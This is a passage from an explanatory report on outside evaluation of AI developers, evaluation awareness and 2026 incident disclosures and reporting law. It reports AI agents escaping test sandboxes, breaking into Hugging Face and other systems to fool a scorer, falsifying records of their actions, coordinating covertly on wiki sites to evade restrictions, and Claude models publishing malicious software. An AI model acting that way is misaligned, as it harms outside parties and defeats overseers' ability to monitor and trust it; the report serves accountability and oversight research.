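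In October Anthropic gave six METR employees offices, company laptops and access to internal systems. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without approval, though Anthropic may remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. METR may describe what kind of material was removed and dispute the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. So far only METR has these terms. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers do narrow reviews and still need permission to publish.

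McCandlish stressed that the investigation of research speed had begun earlier and was separate from this arrangement. November's heavy redactions are therefore not a fair test of the October terms. It is also unclear whether the new categories would have covered the same evidence, which Anthropic said it removed because it could help competitors go faster.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, each with a limited subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a smaller, six-week study of the tests OpenAI uses to judge its models' behaviour after training. METR will examine OpenAI's largest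 run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings.

| Review | What reviewers could see | What the developer could block | Could reviewers declare redactions? |
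|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's February research section | Survey questions, monitoring results, written answers | The whole review | Yes (there were none) |
| METR on Anthropic's August misalignment section | Only the internal version of the risk report | The whole review | Reviewers stated that there were none |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Code, documents and some staff | Sensitive details, in a summary that was already brief | No |
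| METR on research speed at Anthropic, August–October | Internal measurements and about 15 interviews | Any non-public information | Yes, and whether findings depended on them |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October | Tools similar to those of internal risk staff | A few kinds of information | Yes, and reviewers can dispute them |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI, from November | Selected models, training data and staff | Confidential information | Yes, and how they affect the conclusions |

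*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The terms thus distinguish selective publication from other kinds of withholding. Readers can't verify the reason for a particular cut, but Apollo can see what was removed and say what difference it makes. OpenAI may also ask its assessors to delay publication. Delay matters more for AI than for most products, because a report published a few months late may describe a model the company has already replaced.

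Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. A sceptical reader could treat the refusal as bad news, as in the theory of unraveling, but OpenAI might also refuse because the statement was wrong or revealed a trade secret.

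OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access", but critics thought the programme fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also includes OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

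The restriction on conversations could matter more than the one on documents. METR learned of the missing survey answer because it could ask follow-up questions, and an assessor can't request a file without knowing it exists. An employee worried about a model is also unlikely to say so while a manager is listening.

### Four levels of assurance

"Independently assessed" could describe any row of the table, so readers need a way to tell a brief test from a long investigation. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how confident an outsider can reasonably be in the result.

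At level 1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time, with limited access, and take much of what the company tells them on trust. This resembles the better outside evaluations that developers already arrange. At level 2, auditors get more non-public information and examine the company's practices as well as the model. At level 3, they check more deeply and continuously, and rely less on the company's word. At level 4, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues intend level 4 to provide the kind of assurance that countries would want before relying on each other's compliance with a treaty.

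They recommend level 1 as a starting point for developers of the most advanced AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top levels depend on techniques that researchers have not yet developed, such as ways to prove what a company's computers have been doing without revealing its secrets.

The levels measure how hard an audit would be to fool, not how dangerous a model is. A level 1 audit could find a serious fault, and a level 4 audit could confirm that a company had accurately described a risky model. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that companies seldom make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. The scheme doesn't solve this problem. An auditor with complete access would still have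 to exercise judgment, much as one does when deciding whether a forest would have survived without a carbon project. Cotra concludes that the evidence itself should be open, so that other researchers can argue about what it means.

### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have reasonable grounds for withholding some information. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would hurt the company commercially and show competitors how to go faster. If the danger comes from AI advancing too quickly, publishing those details would increase it. Companies also worry that evaluators who have worked inside one developer will take its secrets to another.

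The argument is sound within limits, but it is most persuasive for the evidence that matters most. A better explanation of why research is speeding up is more useful both to a competitor and to anyone assessing the risk. The telegram that Britain shortened in 1914 raised the same problem.

AI developers can keep information from competitors and still disclose it to others. Drug companies give the FDA full results without giving them to rivals, and thezvi suggests that the US Congress should demand the complete METR report. Earlier reviews were more modest. For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) read both the full and the redacted drafts and published its opinion of the cuts. Readers could then learn whether a knowledgeable outsider thought the omissions reasonable, which has some value even though they must take the outsider's word for it.

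### Models that recognise a test

Even with full access to a developer's files, reviewers would still have some doubts about its tests, because the model may behave differently when it is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*. Apollo Research and OpenAI have shown in joint work that models' awareness of testing and oversight affects their behaviour. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

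If a badly behaved model can recognise every test, a pass is no evidence of good behaviour, whoever runs the test. Volkswagen's software created the same problem for laboratory emissions tests. With AI, though, the developer may be deceived too, because training that rewards good test results may teach a model to look good on tests without anyone programming it to cheat. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether this has happened with the results companies publish.

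Ordinary use is the nearest equivalent in AI to the road tests that exposed Volkswagen, and reviewers have relied on it. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. It also recommended a deeper study of evaluation awareness, since similar behaviour might have gone undetected.

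That evidence is missing for a model such as Model 2, which only Anthropic can use, so what anyone notices about its behavior depends on the company's own monitoring. A model that behaved well for weeks in ordinary use might also be waiting for a better opportunity, or might lack the ability to do serious damage until its successor arrives. Assessors can respond by disguising tests as real work, reading a model's reasoning, or studying records of how it behaved when it had no reason to think it was being tested. Apollo's project at OpenAI includes this last approach and also examines whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable if it occurred.

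## AI incident reports and what emerged by other routes

Tests and risk reports cover what a model might do. In 2026 several AI developers also had to explain real incidents in which their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers or took over outside websites. No regulator holds a complete file on these events, but in three cases the developer's first disclosure can be compared with outsiders' findings or its own later work.

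| | Hugging Face breach | German wiki | Intrusions by Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| When it happened | July 2026 | May to early July 2026 | One in January 2026, three others by late July |
| Who found it | Hugging Face and OpenAI | A site moderator, then outside researchers | Anthropic, in its own records |
| Who told the public | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | The press on 4 September | Anthropic on 30 July |
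| What came out later | Hundreds of agents took part, and some falsified their records | Agents had used at least ten more sites | A fourth intrusion and a harsher view of the first three |

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not yet know which model was responsible, according to a chronology by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability with the usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to find material that would help them cheat on the test.

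OpenAI called these findings preliminary. A week later it added that the models had also got into four accounts on other online services, and into a few more during other tests. It said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Until then people had believed only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

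METR also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI had written in July that they were trying to get the test's solutions. The agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions too, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale.

None of this proves that OpenAI hid anything in July. Its investigation was still underway in August, and METR says OpenAI's understanding changed alongside its own. But some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July response did not know. A company can in good faith disclose everything its leaders know and still leave out important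 facts known to another team.

METR's investigation had limits too. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which restricted them to events between 26 June and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that this excluded the May activity and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, during which the agents read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI could redact anything not already public. METR said that, apart from the redactions it pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

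OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It invited the researchers back twice, after they questioned how it had compiled the data and then pointed out that the data were incomplete. Even then, they had over a thousand very long records to study and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that METR itself says are often unreliable.

METR also admitted that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this worry affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. The admission is credible because it is against METR's interest, and readers should allow that the report's tone may be gentler as a result of that worry.

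### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language website for programmers that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Willison's summary of the researchers' report dates the first posts by AI agents there to 24 May. On 2 June a moderator noticed what looked like spam and began deleting it. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits in a week, and stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst at the start of July.

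Seetharaman and Satter broke the story for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. A group including Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd had found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents, and counted more than 15,000. The agents had used the site to share ways to cheat on tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and disguise what they were doing.

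The researchers had no access to OpenAI's records, so they had to infer who was responsible from other evidence. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link with OpenAI. Server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and that OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly afterwards. The employees' visits were probably the strongest evidence, because an agent can call itself anything and many companies rent Microsoft's computers.

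The account of what OpenAI knew came from people familiar with the matter, because the edits could not show it. Two of them told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that others at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the internal investigation.

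OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. It said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that breach. It also said it had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents. It disputed one expert's claim that the agents' tampering with the site was attempted hacking. It declined to comment on the main findings because Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it their report before publication.

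The next day OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards and said such incidents called for more transparency, as Satter reported. It acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly and promised a framework for reporting similar ones. The confirmation settled who was responsible, but OpenAI gave it only after the evidence was public, so it deserves little credit as a voluntary admission.

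Reuters soon reported at least 10 more affected sites, and by 9 September researchers had counted at least 12, according to *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026). The man who hosts DseWiki and five other affected sites told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him.

### OpenAI's new reporting rule

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed on 16 September, with reports on six more incidents. In one, a model found a login key online, used it without permission, failed to get the figures it was looking for, and made them up. OpenAI described its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, and said it had often waited until it had several incidents to publish together.

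The delays could be long. In another of the six incidents, a model secretly uploaded a file to the internet so it could cite the file as a source. This happened in October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI discovered it on 25 May 2026, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, and disclosed it 114 days later.

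Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can flag an incident, and safety staff decide whether to publish it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little more investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, and the Hugging Face breach would have counted as one, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The deadlines therefore don't apply to the incidents that outsiders most need to hear about, although these do take longer to investigate properly.

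OpenAI still chooses which incidents to publish. Readers could better judge its selection if it also published how many incidents employees flagged, just as a trial registry lets them notice missing results. OpenAI warned that the six reports do not indicate how often its models misbehave.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

Nine days after OpenAI's first statement on Hugging Face, Anthropic published the results of a search that the statement had prompted. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

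The search had missed a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering records for METR, and they included a fourth intrusion, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. METR's investigation therefore improved Anthropic's account before METR published anything.

Anthropic's assessment of 9 September describes a much wider search, covering about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model did and the reasoning it wrote down). A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

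Checking that the search finds the known incidents again is useful, but with only four of them it is a weak test. A search with a 50% chance of catching each incident, independently of the others, would find all four about 6% of the time. A search with an 80% chance would find all four about 41% of the time, so a search that passes this test could easily be missing one incident in five.

Using Claude as the reviewer raises another doubt. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the most serious incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that its environment was simulated. If Claude made the same mistake as the model it was reviewing, it would overlook such incidents too. The first scan also looked only for internet access, so the search could not establish how often Claude had misbehaved in other ways.

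Anthropic's September assessment was harsher than its July report. In July it had treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. In September it concluded that Claude had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the internet was real, and had pursued its task recklessly. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. When Anthropic reran parts of that episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually went ahead, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

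Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said. The same lesson applies to readers of incident reports, because a model's explanation of its own conduct also needs checking.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident in addition to these four, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic's September assessment left this incident for later analysis.

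Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four intrusions for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic has allowed its staff to share confidential information. Eight weeks from the announcement would have ended in early November. METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research was a separate project, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In late November, METR's list of updates included nothing on the intrusions. This is weak evidence that METR had published no result, because the list also left out its August report on OpenAI.

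### How far to believe the admissions

Both companies admitted that their models had attacked other people's computers, and neither had any reason to invent that. But OpenAI gave up less by admitting it than it might appear, because Hugging Face had already announced the breach, was reconstructing what happened and had gone to the police. OpenAI would have risked exposure if it had kept quiet. Anthropic found the intrusions in its own files and chose to publish them, which makes its admission a stronger statement against interest.

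Anthropic still benefited from its timing. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's three smaller incidents looked less shocking than they would have a month earlier, and a company that admitted nothing might have looked as if it had not checked. Axios reports that Meta also disclosed an incident in the following weeks. This resembles unraveling, but outsiders did not know whether the other developers had searched for incidents or what they had found.

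Anthropic also stressed that each incident involved one model working alone, and that Claude had never tried to hide the evidence. Both claims set its models apart from OpenAI's, so they serve its interests and need separate support, which METR's investigation could provide.

Both companies correctly admitted in their first reports that the attacks had happened, but their accounts of the attacks were incomplete and partly wrong. OpenAI's statement did not indicate that hundreds of agents had taken part, and the company misjudged what the agents were after. Anthropic missed an intrusion and judged its model's reasoning too favourably. Readers can usually rely on the damaging admission in an early incident report, but should expect the number of incidents and the explanation to change.

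We cannot tell from these cases how many incidents go unreported. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 work out to about one in 23,500, but this rate is a poor guide to how often Claude would break into real systems in ordinary use, or to what a model would do in a test that had accidentally given it internet access. Four of the six runs were repeats of one test, and all six came from tests that told the model to hack something. Estimating the share of incidents that companies miss or withhold would require an independent check of randomly chosen records, like the one on hospitals.

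Counting news stories would not help either. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the wiki episode and the Hugging Face breach in one entry, although OpenAI says they were unrelated. It gives the number of wiki messages as more than 18,000. One news report gives the researchers' own count as more than 15,000 edits, and another gives it as about 17,000 posts.

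### What the law requires

In December 2026, California and the European Union (EU) both required AI developers to report certain incidents. New York had passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, but it would not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's AI Act sets out a general duty to report incidents involving the most powerful models, and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives the details.

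| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from model theft or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
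| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
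| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on the risk of serious incidents | General state employment law | EU whistleblower directive; the code also rules out retaliation |

CounselStack lists California's deadlines, and BillTrack50 (2025) gives the maximum fine. For New York, Davis Polk names the department that will receive the reports, and Braidwood (2026) gives the deadline and penalties.

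In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined whether the American laws required the Hugging Face breach to be reported. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and nobody was hurt. The fourth requires that the model used deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, that it did so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and that the incident demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

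Arnold and Llerena thought the second condition was arguably met, since OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, not deception. They were less sure of the first, because in July nobody had reported whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. METR's later finding that agents had falsified their records makes the first condition easier to satisfy. The third remains the hardest, because a costly but limited break-in falls far short of a catastrophe. The developer, which has an interest in the answer, is the first to judge whether California law requires a report, and OpenAI could therefore reasonably have concluded that it did not.

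The European code fits the breach better because it specifically covers cyberattacks. But the AI Act regulates models on the European market, and OpenAI says a model it used only internally was mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part, so OpenAI could not easily argue that the Act was irrelevant. The Commission did not gain the power to fine developers of such models until 2 August 2026, after the breach. Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

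Anthropic's incidents raise the same question about models under test in Europe. They probably fall outside California's law, since they injured nobody and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. Whether they involved deception is not completely clear, because Mythos 5 more readily admitted possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its replies.

The wiki episode is the least likely of the three to have triggered a duty to report, and OpenAI probably broke no reporting law by keeping quiet about it. The agents discussed ways of getting round OpenAI's restrictions, but filling a dormant website with messages hardly demonstrates a greater risk of catastrophe and would be difficult to call a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code. A watchdog quoted in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) also thought American transparency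 laws would not cover such events.

Even a mandatory report might have told the public very little. New York will ask for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI. OpenAI's voluntary statement of 21 July contained far more. California exempts its reports from public-records requests, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. It will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027, according to Fisher Phillips.

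Another weakness is that California's 15 days start only when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never searches its records will not miss the deadline. Anthropic found its January intrusion in August, and under such a rule those seven months would not have counted toward the deadline. The European code partly addresses this by committing its signatories to have methods for identifying serious incidents.

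A developer that does discover a reportable incident may also find the American fines easy to afford. California's maximum fine is $1 million, only two and a half times the roughly $400,000 in free computing credits that METR estimates it used in its six-day investigation of OpenAI. A fine of 3% of turnover would deter a large company much more.

### Who can safely speak up

Outsiders could find the edits on the German wiki, but only insiders could say when OpenAI had learned of them. California's law gives limited protection to employees whose work concerns the risk of serious incidents. It covers them when they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An employee who thought the wiki episode was serious would have had trouble meeting that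 test. The law protects reports to the authorities or to certain people within the company, but not to journalists.

SB 53 doesn't protect outside evaluators, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A METR employee who saw a serious problem during a review would have to rely on the terms METR had negotiated with the developer. The broader EU whistleblower directive covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or the public is in imminent danger.

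Arnold and Llerena want reporting laws to cover incidents that reveal unexpected model abilities or failed safety measures before anyone is hurt. To limit the burden, they suggest a brief notice at first and a full report once the developer has dealt with the problem. They also want the law to cover models that companies use only internally and to let authorities investigate. In a later article quoted by Common Dreams, they call for a federal body that could demand documents and testimony, because as far as they knew, the only people who had examined the Hugging Face breach did so with OpenAI's consent.

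A broader duty to report could also discourage developers from looking for incidents, since each one they found would bring paperwork and bad publicity. Voluntary reporting already has a similar problem, because a company that discloses a lot attracts more scrutiny than one that discloses nothing. Arnold and Llerena propose letting developers combine and anonymise some of their reports, and setting minimum standards for risk assessments so that a company could not avoid reporting by assessing its risks carelessly.
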